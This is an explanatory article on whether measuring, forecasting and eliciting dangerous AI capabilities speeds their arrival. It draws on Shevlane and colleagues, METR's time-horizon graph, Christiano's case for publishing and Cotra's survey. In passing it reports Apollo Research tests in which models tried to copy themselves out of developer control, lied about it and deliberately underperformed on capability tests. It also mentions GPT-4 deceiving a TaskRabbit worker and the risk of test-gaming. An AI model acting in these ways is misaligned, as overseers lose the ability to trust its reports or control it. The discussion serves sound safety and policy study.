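# How forecasting and eliciting dangerous AI abilities can speed their arrival

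## What capability forecasting and elicitation are, and how they could bring danger forward

Capability forecasting means trying to predict what future artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and when. Capability elicitation means getting the best possible performance out of an existing system. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups do both, mainly to learn whether a system could cause severe harm before anyone uses it that way. But the same work can make harmful abilities arrive sooner. Investors may pay for a larger model because of a forecast, and developers can use a tester's new technique to improve their next product or use test problems as training material. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and what testers should therefore keep private.

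### Dangerous capabilities and how researchers look for them

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause severe harm if people misuse it or if the system uses it for ends that nobody intended. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which had contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, lists nine: attacking computer systems, deceiving people, persuading and manipulating them, devising political strategy, acquiring or building weapons, planning over long periods, developing other AI systems, understanding its own situation (including whether it is being tested), and spreading beyond its developer's control. The paper's examples of extreme harm include tens of thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The list cannot settle every case, because an ability such as finding flaws in software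 helps both the engineer who repairs them and the intruder who exploits them. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, therefore defines dangerous capabilities in relation to a threat model, an account of who would do what with the ability.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. A model may be able to write a convincing lie without ever offering one. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, uses "evaluation" to mean the whole measurement process, including the tasks, the test conditions and the grading. Including the conditions matters because the same model can score very differently when they change.

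Before a large training run, a developer can forecast the planned model's abilities by testing smaller or earlier models and extrapolating, sometimes with a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates performance to size, data or computing power. Other forecasters extend a trend across models already on the market. Shevlane and colleagues recommended extrapolating from weaker models but said the main weakness of this method is that some abilities emerge only at greater scale, so tests of the small models miss them.

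### A programming task, first asked plainly

A harmless example shows what elicitation adds. A tester gives a model no tools and one attempt to write a small web service that follows a written specification. The model gets the name of one function wrong, and the program crashes. Judging by this test alone, the model cannot do the task.

The tester then places the same model in a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools, keep notes and act in many steps. The model runs its program, reads the error message, corrects the name and runs the program again. The tester also lets the model start over several times and keeps whichever version passes the checks. The model now succeeds, although the model itself has not changed.

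Repeated attempts alone can account for much of such a gain. If each attempt independently has a one-in-five chance of working, the chance that at least one of five works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. This only helps where someone can easily tell a working answer from a broken one, which is usually true of programming and breaking into computers, but not of work that needs a laboratory experiment to check each answer.

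The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does when simply asked and what it does with help. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about a model without an account of the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds, and having copies of a model criticise one another. AISI also cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computation would have. It sees promise in elicitation as an inexpensive forecasting method, because what a model does today with a lot of help may indicate what a later model will do with little.

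Some failures reflect a real limit on what a model can do rather than poor elicitation. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models, recommended in its guidelines that testers separate "spurious" failures from "real" ones. If a model submits its answer without checking it, despite having plenty of budget left, the failure is spurious because a reminder in the scaffold would fix it. A failure caused by wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept is probably real. METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall into such groups.

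METR (2024) did publish a measurement of the gap in the same month. It ran versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks, most of them as harmless as the web service above. With only its initial training and a simple scaffold, the model succeeded on 5% of the tasks. After OpenAI trained it further, it succeeded on 30% in a comparable scaffold. METR then added better tools and had the model generate eight possible actions at every step, with a second model choosing among them. This raised the success rate to 38%, though the gain was not statistically significant. OpenAI's further training therefore closed far more of the gap than METR's changes did. If this held generally, it would limit how much testers could give away. But METR could not retrain the model freely, its tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, and GPT-4 is several generations old.

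METR gave three reasons for testers to put effort into elicitation, even though their methods might be useful to the wrong people. Thieves or insiders could modify a model they had obtained; the users of a widely available model will between them try many approaches; and a developer might have adjusted a model so that it fails a particular test while keeping the ability. Another reason is overhang, meaning ability that existing models could show with little extra work but that nobody has yet drawn out. A tester who only asks plainly will miss it. Shevlane and colleagues gave the example of GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers demonstrated that asking it to reason step by step could raise its performance significantly. In the discussion of *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, one participant says testers face a dilemma,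 because they either overlook the relevant abilities and create false confidence or end up doing competitive elicitation work in public.

### Acceleration, proliferation and harm during a test

Discussions of the downside often run together three effects that call for different evidence and different remedies.

*Acceleration* means that an ability appears at the frontier, among the most capable systems in existence, earlier than it otherwise would have. If the tester in the example publishes the scaffold, and a leading developer reaches the next level of programming ability three months sooner by adopting it, the publication has caused acceleration. Establishing this requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, which nobody can observe directly. If the developer's own engineers were already about to build the same scaffold, the publication would not have caused any acceleration.

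*Proliferation* is the spread of an existing ability to more actors. The same scaffold might let a small group with a freely downloadable model do what only the leading companies' customers could do before, even though the frontier has not moved. Proliferation is easier to observe than acceleration, since researchers can compare what different models do at a given date.

*Harm during a test* can occur without publication or a second party. A model with access to a command line might delete the wrong files or contact a machine outside the test. The remedy is containment, since secrecy, which may slow the other two effects, does not help here. A single disclosure policy therefore cannot deal with all three effects, and evidence of one is not evidence of another. For example, a method for drawing an old ability out of an old model can add to proliferation without advancing the frontier, while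 a private tip to the leading company may advance the frontier without adding to proliferation.

### The hazards that Shevlane and colleagues set out

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* argues for testing, but section 5.2 describes four hazards of it. Testing could advance and spread dangerous capabilities, add to competitive pressure between developers, produce superficial improvements in safety, and cause harm while it is under way. Shevlane and colleagues treat advancing and spreading capabilities as one hazard, and under it they distinguish four kinds of hazardous material.

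A published result could show that a new offensive technology works, and so encourage investment in weapons programmes, cyber-attack or the digital repression of citizens. The paper borrows the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison with the atomic bomb, whose most valuable secret in the 1940s is said to have been that it was possible. A government that knows a technology is possible can spend heavily on it with less fear of wasting the money. The comparison fits an unreleased model best, because once a model is on sale any customer can find out a good deal about what it does.

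Other actors could use an evaluation dataset to fine-tune their own models, that is, to train them further on its small, chosen set of problems. For example, if one team writes a few hundred programming tasks with answers to test its model, another team could train a model on them.

**Elicitation techniques.** If prompts, training tasks or fine-tuning data draw an ability out of one model, a bad actor may be able to use them on similar models. Shevlane and colleagues urge particular caution with techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to develop, presumably because others would soon find the obvious ones anyway.

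Researchers sometimes train a model to be dangerous so they can study it. This adds little new if they use an off-the-shelf method. But if producing the dangerous ability would itself be a research contribution, the paper considers the work "arguably comparable" to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists give a virus new properties, such as easier transmission, to understand the threat. Such work may need very high security and a demanding risk assessment beforehand.

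Sharing test results could increase competitive pressure. Rivals who see results before a release could learn that a product is coming and rush their own. Because scores for dangerous abilities often track a model's general ability, a company could also learn from them that it is falling behind, and cut back on safety to catch up. One option in the paper is for developers to tell each other only that a model has passed certain high thresholds, and to withhold the details until deployment.

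Superficial improvement is a different kind of problem because it makes the test itself unreliable. Developers might train a model on the evaluations, by accident if the problems have leaked onto the internet or on purpose to pass an audit. Volkswagen similarly rigged its cars to pass emissions tests. The model would then pass without being safer. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest that testers keep some evaluations private.

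As an example of harm during testing, they cite an exercise in which testers had GPT-4 write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. In an extreme case, a model could escape control during a badly managed test of whether it can spread by itself. Incidents in 2026 have since provided concrete examples of the general hazard.

The paper lists reasons these materials could speed up or spread an ability, but it does not estimate how much any of the materials would do so. It still concludes that developers should invest in the tests.

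### Who runs the tests, and how fast the abilities are moving

Most testing takes place inside the companies that build the models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 that describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Governments also test models. AISI has been building a team since November 2023 and, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, describes it as one of the largest of its kind in the world. In June 2026, AISI announced that it was open-sourcing parts of its evaluation software. METR, an independent group, is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes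 research from early 2026 on how the choice of scaffold changes that measurement.

The European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, released in July 2025, calls for thorough elicitation. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, regards the code as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign it commit to using at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to matching the capabilities of people who might misuse the model. They can hardly do so without developing the kind of technique that Shevlane and colleagues considered hazardous to share.

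The abilities under test are changing quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In July, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reported in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software had risen by over 1,000% following new AI capabilities. They also estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. If that estimate holds, whatever abilities testers find in a leading model will be available to far more people within about a year, whether or not the testers publish.

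### Where opinion divides

Some researchers would publish measurements widely, because governments and developers can't prepare for abilities they underestimate. Others would hold measurements back because they think publishing them speeds development. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by a contributor to METR's set of tasks, applies this view to the time-horizon chart. A third group, including Shevlane and colleagues, would keep testing but decide what to disclose based on how hazardous each kind of material is.

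Much of the disagreement is about facts. It is unclear whether the investment and the techniques would have arrived at about the same time without the testers, whether a forecast helps anyone build the ability it predicts, and how often test problems end up as training material. It is also unclear whether elicitation reveals an ability the model already has or, once it involves further training, creates it. Even if all of this were known, it would still be unclear whether a published result is more useful to the people who could build or misuse the ability or to those who have to guard against it.

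## The case for measuring dangerous abilities and publishing the results

In a July 2023 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that testers should share most of what they learn about language models, even if this draws investment into AI and speeds it up. At the time, Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, later became METR. He had helped start the work he was defending by encouraging the team to test for dangerous capabilities. The team asked him to put his view in writing, but he spoke only for himself and described the essay as an outline rather than a complete argument.

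Christiano wanted testers to share their tasks, the software for running them, the results for particular agents (language models in scaffolds), and descriptions of what the agents do well and badly. He also wanted them to share details of agent design that they could not easily separate from the results, even if those details might improve slightly on the state of the art. At about the same time, ARC Evals described its tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of the agents. Christiano thought it should eventually release considerably more.

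### Why underestimating a model is dangerous

Christiano was concerned about the risk of AI systems taking control away from people, and he expected most of that risk over the next few years to come from surprise. A developer that underestimates its model will take too few precautions. For example, how much a company spends on security depends on how much damage it thinks a stolen model could do. Even a cautious developer can go wrong if it assumes that its model can't tell a test from real use or can't find a way around human control.

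He also expected information about capabilities to be extremely important in determining government policy, more so than in determining investment, unless an alarming incident came first, such as an AI system taking over a data centre. He argued that clearer evidence would also make reckless policies harder to defend. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent", but said the effect was hard to quantify.

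Test results may not produce agreement. Open Philanthropy pointed to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which sceptical and worried experts made the same predictions about standard benchmarks but still disagreed about the danger. It concluded that tests needed to be harder and closer to real work, so that a high score would make sceptics reconsider and a low score would reassure worried experts. It had only preliminary evidence that such tests change people's minds.

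### How testing effort affects detection

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model the risk of surprise mathematically. They place danger on a single scale and calculate how far a system is likely to pass a chosen threshold before testers notice. They assume that testers can rank their tests by the severity of the danger each one detects, and that there are no false alarms. The testers' estimate is the highest level of danger any test has revealed, so it can be too low but never too high.

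What testers control is the sensitivity of their tests, r(u), which is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level u. If the true level of danger has reached D, the probability that testers have missed the crossing of a threshold T is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from T to D.

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between the threshold and the system's true level. If sensitivity is a constant k, the probability of a miss is exp(−k(D − T)), which shrinks as the system moves further past the threshold. On average, the estimate is about 1/k below the true level.

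Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a danger scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and danger that rises by one unit per time step. Testers with a sensitive set of tests notice the crossing after 0.5 steps on average, and testers with a quarter of that sensitivity take 1.5 steps. These averages exclude cases in which testers never notice. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the figures, and at 0.5 the chance that danger reaches the top of the scale before testers notice the crossing is exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%.

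If the testers lack the resources to write new tests and sensitivity drops to 0.1 beyond level 6, the weaker set covers one unit past the threshold at its old sensitivity and four units at the reduced one. The chance of a miss becomes exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 41%. With the stronger set it is about 9%, because the tests just past the threshold catch most crossings. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested region, Bova and colleagues find that both sets miss it more than 80% of the time.

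Bova and colleagues also simulate what happens if competition leads developers to cut spending on new tests. The early tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, which may convince people that the dangers are well understood. Then the systems' abilities exceed what the tests can measure, and the error rises suddenly. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe dangers. Testers who start late must spend more in less time to have even a moderate chance of detecting those dangers.

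The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They could not easily work out the sensitivity of real evaluations such as METR's. More importantly for Christiano's argument, testing in the model has no effect on the speed of AI progress, and nobody publishes anything. The model therefore supports testing early and thoroughly but has no bearing on whether to publish. If testing did speed up progress, the same tests would detect a system just as far past the threshold, but people would have had less time to prepare.

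### Christiano's estimate of the cost

Christiano accepted that sharing could speed up AI in two ways. People who had underestimated the models might invest more, and researchers might make faster progress once they understood the models' limitations. His "wild guess", which was not based on any measurement, was that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from this acceleration. At that ratio, if the benefits cut the risk by 20%, acceleration would shrink the reduction to between 16% and 18%. The benefits would still exceed the harm if he had overstated the ratio somewhat, but not if he had overstated it tenfold.

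One of his reasons was that the people most eager to scale up AI were already running into shortages of chips, money and trained researchers, so making more people enthusiastic would add relatively little. He thought policy was more sensitive to consensus and clarity. He also argued that the people driving progress already have a good sense of what language models can do from working with them, so published results mostly inform outsiders.

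This last argument has a gap. Christiano thought most of the acceleration would come through interest and investment rather than better research, and many investors are outsiders too. A result that is not new to engineers could still persuade someone to pay for a larger model. This possibility is central to the later dispute over METR's time-horizon chart.

Christiano also doubted that new techniques depended much on testers. Several people independently prompted GPT-3 to reason step by step within two months of its release, and OpenAI staff had discussed the idea before training the model. He said the technique failed to spread because it did not yet work very well and few people had access to GPT-3. This is compatible with the long delay that Shevlane and colleagues described, since a technique can be discovered early and become widely known much later. But if so, testers who publicise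 a technique may speed up its adoption even if they did not invent it.

One commenter on the essay thought the main question was what people would have tried anyway. If users are about to build a reckless agent, it seems clearly good for testers to try a similar one first under controlled conditions. Building a better agent than users would have made, or building one much sooner, is harder to justify. The commenter admitted that testers cannot know in advance which case they are in.

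Another worried that developers would compete for the best score on ARC Evals' tests, and suggested publishing only the highest score any model got on each task. ARC Evals replied that it had published only how many agents completed each task, which also made models harder to compare.

### Trading a day now for time later

Christiano was particularly unconcerned about speeding up agents. He reasoned that if companies spent billions on larger models and only millions on agents, an overhang of cheap improvements to agents would build up, and developers would make them in a rush once investment caught up. Making some of them earlier would leave fewer for later. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day now through better agents would slow it by about half a day later.

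He also guessed that a day of preparation would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful. Researchers could then study dangerous failures in the laboratory, on systems closer to the ones they were worried about. He thought governments would also take the problem more seriously, because policy responded largely to what AI systems could do.

Let c be the share of a day that comes back later, and v the value of a later day compared with a day now. Speeding up by one day gives a net result of cv − 1, measured in present days. With c = 0.5 and v = 2 the result is zero, so the trade breaks even. Christiano was sympathetic to values of c anywhere from 0 to 0.9, which give very different answers:

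| Share of a day returned (c) | Net result if a later day is worth the same (v = 1) | If it is worth twice as much (v = 2) | If it is worth four times as much (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

At Christiano's own value of two, the result ranges from losing a full day to gaining 0.8 of a day. If later days are worth no more than present ones, speeding up is a loss throughout his range. But he expected time for policy work to double in value several times, which would favour the last column. None of these values comes from data, so the arithmetic cannot show whether speeding up agents does good or harm. Christiano himself was ambivalent about accelerating agents, strongly discouraged anyone from doing it deliberately as a safety measure, and thought that by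 2023 faster AI progress in general was probably harmful.

The half-day figure also depended on agents receiving little investment. Christiano noted that c must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding everything up by one day brings the future one day closer. c is positive in areas with little investment and negative in areas with a lot. By this reasoning, c for agents should have fallen as companies turned them into major products, and could be negative by now.

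One commenter pointed out that the trade assumes the next big advance will not itself be catastrophic, because if it is, no time can be gained later. Another argued that investing in agents builds the skill to make good use of future, stronger models. This would make c smaller, because some of the early work would speed up later progress.

### Whether agents turned out to be unusually safe

Christiano also tolerated faster progress on agents because he considered them an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. The agents he described break a task into steps that people can understand, and at each step the model chooses an action that a person would approve of. If agents work well, developers can reach a given level of ability with a smaller underlying model, which he thought was less likely to be deceptive. He said it looked as though agents could become as useful as people before there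 was any serious reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how its developers score it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments that developers might not keep building agents this way. He expected them to train models by trial and error on complicated, game-like tasks, so that more of the planning would happen inside the model, where people could not easily inspect it. He thought this was among the worst ways AI could develop. Christiano replied that such training would probably improve performance only marginally, if at all, and offered to bet on the general trend.

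Both men were partly right. Christiano predicted that step-by-step reasoning and tool use would increasingly outperform immediate answers, and a later commenter cited supporting research. But from late 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, developers used large-scale trial-and-error training to produce reasoning models, and the gains were substantial. METR's GPT-4 experiment, in which further training helped far more than a better scaffold, was an early sign of this.

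Early tests also gave evidence against the safety claim. Bova and colleagues describe tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, in which models tried to copy themselves out of their developer's control and often lied about it when questioned. Some deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. The testers had generally told the models to prioritise a particular goal, although some models schemed without a strong instruction to pursue one. These results make it hard to call agents safe in absolute terms, but Christiano's claim was comparative. He thought a good agent with a small model would be safer than an equally capable system that relied on a larger model, and the tests did not compare the two.

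The case for publishing test results does not depend on the claim that agents are especially safe. As another commenter observed, someone who doubts that claim can still believe that understanding AI better reduces risk. Christiano agreed that either reason would be enough. But if agents are not especially safe, testers cannot treat faster progress on them as roughly harmless. That weakens the case for publishing agent designs much more than the case for publishing scores.

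### Cotra's survey of safety researchers

Christiano believed that most safety researchers supported sharing, and said he would become more sceptical if a relevant community turned out to oppose it. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, soon asked some of them a related question. She planned two calls for proposals, one for benchmarks of language-model agents and one for studies and forecasts of what language models would do in the real world. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits outweighed this. She was concerned about the unilateralist's curse, the risk that when several people can each act alone, the most optimistic will go ahead even though most of the others think the action harmful.

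For *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, Cotra (2023) wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. She tried to include academics, company employees, policy specialists and people from more pessimistic groups. She asked whether the funding would do good or harm, leaving aside other uses of the money. Of the 30 who replied, 11 answered "positive" and 14 "lean positive". Four had no idea, one leaned negative, and nobody chose "negative".

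On a separate question about their first instinct, 16 people said they liked the idea and 11, or about 37%, said they felt torn. Since 25 ended up in favour, at least nine of them had not reacted positively at first.

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI, was one of the four who had no idea. He agreed that some visibility into AI capabilities was probably necessary, but thought there was a good chance that evaluations would miss the real problems and give people a false sense of security. He also saw no workable plan for responding to a warning, so even an accurate one might not help. He would have preferred to put the effort into hard limits on AI capabilities, though he could imagine evaluations helping to set and enforce them. This is a weakness in Christiano's case, which assumes that people who understand the danger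 will act on it. Bova and colleagues list a similar barrier to effective testing, which is that developers under deadline pressure may dismiss early warnings as false alarms.

Habryka leaned positive, but his answer depended on what the money would pay for. He thought it would be bad to fund a $5 million project to train a leading model on many different games, but that fine-tuning projects costing less than about $1 million were probably good on balance. Open Philanthropy expected to give $0.3 million to $3 million per project. It excluded proposals that mainly aimed to build better agents, though it accepted that some projects might improve agents along the way.

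One critic argued online that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had considerable influence over funding in the field, chose the 47 people herself, and opened her request by saying she wanted to launch the programme. The survey was not anonymous, so respondents who hoped for a grant, now or later, had a reason to be agreeable. Cotra was married to Christiano, one of the respondents. She disclosed the marriage and said ARC Evals could not apply for the money because of it.

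The missing replies matter less than these problems. Even if all 17 people who did not answer had opposed the funding, 25 of the 47, or 53%, would still have been in favour. No similar calculation can correct for how people were chosen or for pressure to agree with a funder. Cotra acknowledged that the result would depend on whom she asked, and hoped that a large majority would remain under many reasonable ways of choosing people. The survey is fairly good evidence that she was not overriding an objection that many of her colleagues held. It is much weaker evidence that her colleagues were right to support the funding, and it asked about funding a measurement programme, not about publishing every result or technique the programme produced.

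Cotra announced both calls on 10 November 2023 in *Two New Requests for Proposals*. Open Philanthropy's webinar slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, noted that researchers could sometimes reduce the risk of acceleration by keeping a benchmark private. The foundation stopped accepting applications for the benchmark call in July 2024, citing other priorities. In a later call, Open Philanthropy said it still urgently needed harder tests of AI agents, partly because models already scored close to the maximum on some existing tests.

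## The case that publishing measurements speeds up AI development

Christiano expected published test results to speed up AI mainly by attracting interest and investment. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore*, the June 2026 essay about METR's time-horizon graph, argues that this is happening. It calls the graph perhaps the most famous result in AI safety research and concludes that the graph increases existential risk from AI. The essayist is unsure of that conclusion and admires most of METR's other work, but is now less proud of having helped measure general capabilities.

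### The graph and the dates it implies

METR published the graph in March 2025. It had timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then tried AI models on the same tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the month before, succeeded about half the time on tasks that took people about 50 minutes. That task length, which METR calls the model's time horizon, had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 for the best models.

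Thomas Kwa and Ben West co-led METR's time horizon project, according to METR researcher David Rein in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026). Kwa told readers on LessWrong that the time horizon had doubled every three to four months since 2024, but that METR had only six models from that period, so it was unclear which trend would continue (*All of Thomas Kwa's Comments + Replies*).

The choice of trend makes a large difference for planning. A working month is about 167 hours, 200 times as long as 50 minutes, so reaching it takes between seven and eight doublings. Models would complete month-long tasks in mid-2029 if each doubling takes seven months, or in spring 2027 if each takes three and a half. METR's own extrapolations gave similar dates, 2029–2030 and 2027.

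These dates apply to a narrow kind of work. Kwa thought the tasks were fairly representative of well-defined software work that needs little background knowledge, but he made no claim about the average office job. He warned that a single model's horizon could be off by a factor of two for many reasons. The pattern was visible only because METR had measured models over several years and across a very wide range of task lengths.

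### Why a trend might help builders more than the public

The essay holds that AI companies, their investors and their suppliers currently get more use out of the graph than the public does. An investor who believes the trend can put money into a start-up within weeks, and a developer can order more chips. A member of the public can vote or write to a politician, which takes longer and may achieve nothing. The essayist compares this to a tragedy of the commons, in which companies and investors keep the profits from automating work while everyone else bears the job losses and the risk of catastrophe. If that is right, an accurate graph that anyone can read may still do harm, because the people best placed to act on it have the least reason to slow down.

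The essayist also thinks the public has little to learn from the graph. Many people use leading AI systems every day and already have a fairly good idea of what they can do, though it is about six months out of date. Christiano had assumed the opposite, that the builders already knew what their models could do and that published results mostly informed outsiders.

Both claims are plausible about present abilities, but using a chatbot every day does not show how fast time horizons are growing. The leading companies can measure that growth themselves, including on models they have not released. Investors and governments mostly cannot, so they probably learn the most from the graph. The essayist accepts that governments seem to be learning from it and calls this the best counterargument, but doubts that they are drawing good conclusions.

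### Moore's law as a schedule

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate, and predicted that this would continue. The essay quotes him as calling his law "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy" in 2000. Companies knew they would fall behind if they improved their chips more slowly than he predicted, so they all invested enough to keep up. Carver Mead, who coined the term "Moore's law", said in 1992 that it was really about human activity and "what you're allowed to believe".

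The essayist thinks METR's graph likewise both predicts and causes progress. The graph can have this effect if a company expects its rivals to reach a certain level by next year and spends accordingly, even if no one trains a model on METR's tasks or sets a target score. The essayist also suspects that companies aim for higher scores. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's public task descriptions would make targeted training easy, but does not claim that companies do it for the sake of the graph.

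The comparison has weaknesses. Making a new generation of chips requires new machines, materials and designs from many companies, and a shared timetable lets them all invest at once. A prediction that AI will complete eight-hour tasks by a certain date is much less useful to a supplier deciding what to invest in.

AI companies have also progressed faster than the original trend, in which time horizons doubled every seven months. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a *New York Times* article by Kevin Roose reprinted in The Star, reports that by April 2026 they were doubling every three to four months. If companies were easily beating the seven-month pace, trying to match it was probably not what drove their progress. They could have made the faster recent trend their new target, but that trend would have been a result of their progress at least as much as a cause of it.

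One commenter on the essay objected more broadly that scaling laws don't depend on anyone's will, which makes them closer to laws of physics than to Moore's law. This objection answers only part of the argument, because a scaling law can predict what a given amount of computing power will achieve, but people still decide how much to buy.

### Who cited the graph, and why

The essay's best example is *2026*, a January 2026 essay by Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia. They wrote that if there was "one exponential curve to bet on", it was the performance of agents on long tasks, and cited METR's seven-month doubling time. From this they predicted that agents would reliably do a full day of expert work by 2028, a year of work by 2034 and a century of work by 2037.

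Grady and Huang advised startup founders to plan products around what agents would soon be able to do, and told them that the ambitious version of their roadmap had become realistic. This is close to using the graph as a schedule, although these firms build products on AI models rather than developing the models themselves. Such firms could still speed up frontier AI development indirectly by creating demand for models that do not yet exist.

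Their timetable also assumed the slower doubling rate. They estimated that agents at the time could work reliably for about 30 minutes. Reaching an eight-hour day takes four doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would take 28 months, until May 2028. At three and a half months per doubling, agents would reach eight hours in March 2027.

It is harder to tell whether the graph changed what Sequoia did. METR appears in one paragraph of a long essay that also relies on the recent success of coding agents such as Claude Code, advances in reasoning models and a list of AI products already for sale. An investment firm may cite a graph to explain a decision it has already made. The essayist reasonably infers that the graph probably increased venture funding, because venture capitalists follow one another, but doesn't estimate by how much.

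Roose's article in The Star uses stronger language but offers little more evidence. He reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had fought to outdo each other's time-horizon scores, and that companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope of continuing the trend. He also wrote that it might be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart was holding up the global stock market. An OpenAI employee had posted much the same thing in November 2025, so the two remarks may not be independent. Neither Roose nor the employee offered a way to separate the chart's effect from that of the progress it recorded, which investors could also see in products and revenue.

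Roose also reported that optimists cited the graph as a sign that machines would soon match skilled humans, while people worried about safety cited it as a sign of disaster. METR's researchers told him they wanted to find out what was happening in time for policymakers and the public to make good decisions.

The essay also says that an *Atlantic* article by Rogé Karma treated the graph as evidence against an AI bubble. Karma had earlier used METR's work to argue the opposite, so the essayist may have a later article in mind. In the earlier article, quoted by the blog Inside View (2025), he wrote that the promise of distant productivity gains was propping up the US economy, and relied on a METR trial with experienced software developers. Developers in the trial thought AI tools made them about 20% faster when they were 19% slower, and sceptics used the result to argue that the excitement was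 mostly hype. In a follow-up in early 2026, METR estimated that the tools now probably made developers about 20% faster. Published measurements can therefore discourage investment as well as encourage it, which is a problem for a general case against measuring. The essay's objection applies best to a steadily rising trend that anyone can extend.

The evidence that governments use the graph is even weaker. The essay cites an article calling for safeguards from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, but this shows only that someone used the graph to lobby a government. According to a summary of an interview with Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, people in Silicon Valley were excitedly discussing the numbers while policymakers remained largely unaware of them. That supports the essayist's view of who benefits, at least for the period soon after the graph came out. Developers have also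 used such evidence to issue warnings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* combines public benchmarks with the company's own data to argue that AI might start designing its successors sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

The graph may have a lot of influence even if it is wrong. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark has become a leading indicator of AI progress although its design is not good enough for that role. If he is right, publishing the graph could still attract investment while giving governments poor information. That would be worse than the trade-off Christiano had in mind, in which acceleration came with a better understanding.

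### A METR researcher's reply

On a web forum, one reader found METR's time-horizon graph useful for forecasting but called it almost the worst benchmark for AI companies to try to improve on. It rewards acting independently for long periods on tasks relevant to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves. A METR researcher replied in a personal capacity that it was hard to draw attention to time horizons during a period of massive hype without adding to it, but that the project was still highly beneficial overall.

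The researcher argued that companies already believed in recursive self-improvement and were openly pursuing it, but the public did not believe in it. Telling the public what the companies thought would therefore do more to reduce risk than to speed up development. METR could reduce risk further by talking to policymakers and helping companies write safety policies.

The reply then described what we should see if the graph's main effect were to drive investment in self-improving AI. Companies would ask METR how to make their models better agents, businesses would choose which AI to buy by comparing time horizons, and company roadmaps, leaked or public, would include targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter. The researcher thought the world looked very different.

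These predictions are useful because someone could check them, but they only test whether the graph has a dominant effect. A company could spend somewhat more because of the trend without writing a time horizon into its plans. Two of the three signs also concern developers and their customers, while the essayist worries most about how investors behave. The Sequoia essay comes closer to the third sign than the reply suggests, since it contains a dated timetable based on METR's trend. However, it sets no target for a developer.

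Someone in the discussion who appeared to work at a leading developer said that people exaggerate how much the companies care about benchmarks, which most users choosing between AI products have never heard of. This person agreed that developers had reasons to care about long tasks and about automating AI research, but said METR's benchmark had nothing to do with those reasons. This conflicts with Roose's report that companies compete over scores. The commenter may have known more about the developer's decisions than a journalist could, but also had an interest in denying that the company was trying to score well on a benchmark.

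The researcher thought several of METR's choices had limited the pressure on companies to compete. METR did not publish a leaderboard or colour the models by company. It kept many tasks private, though largely to keep the test reliable. It discussed risks in several parts of the paper and added caveats and follow-up studies. METR could have released results less often, sought less publicity or made a worse benchmark, but the researcher found none of these options appealing at the time.

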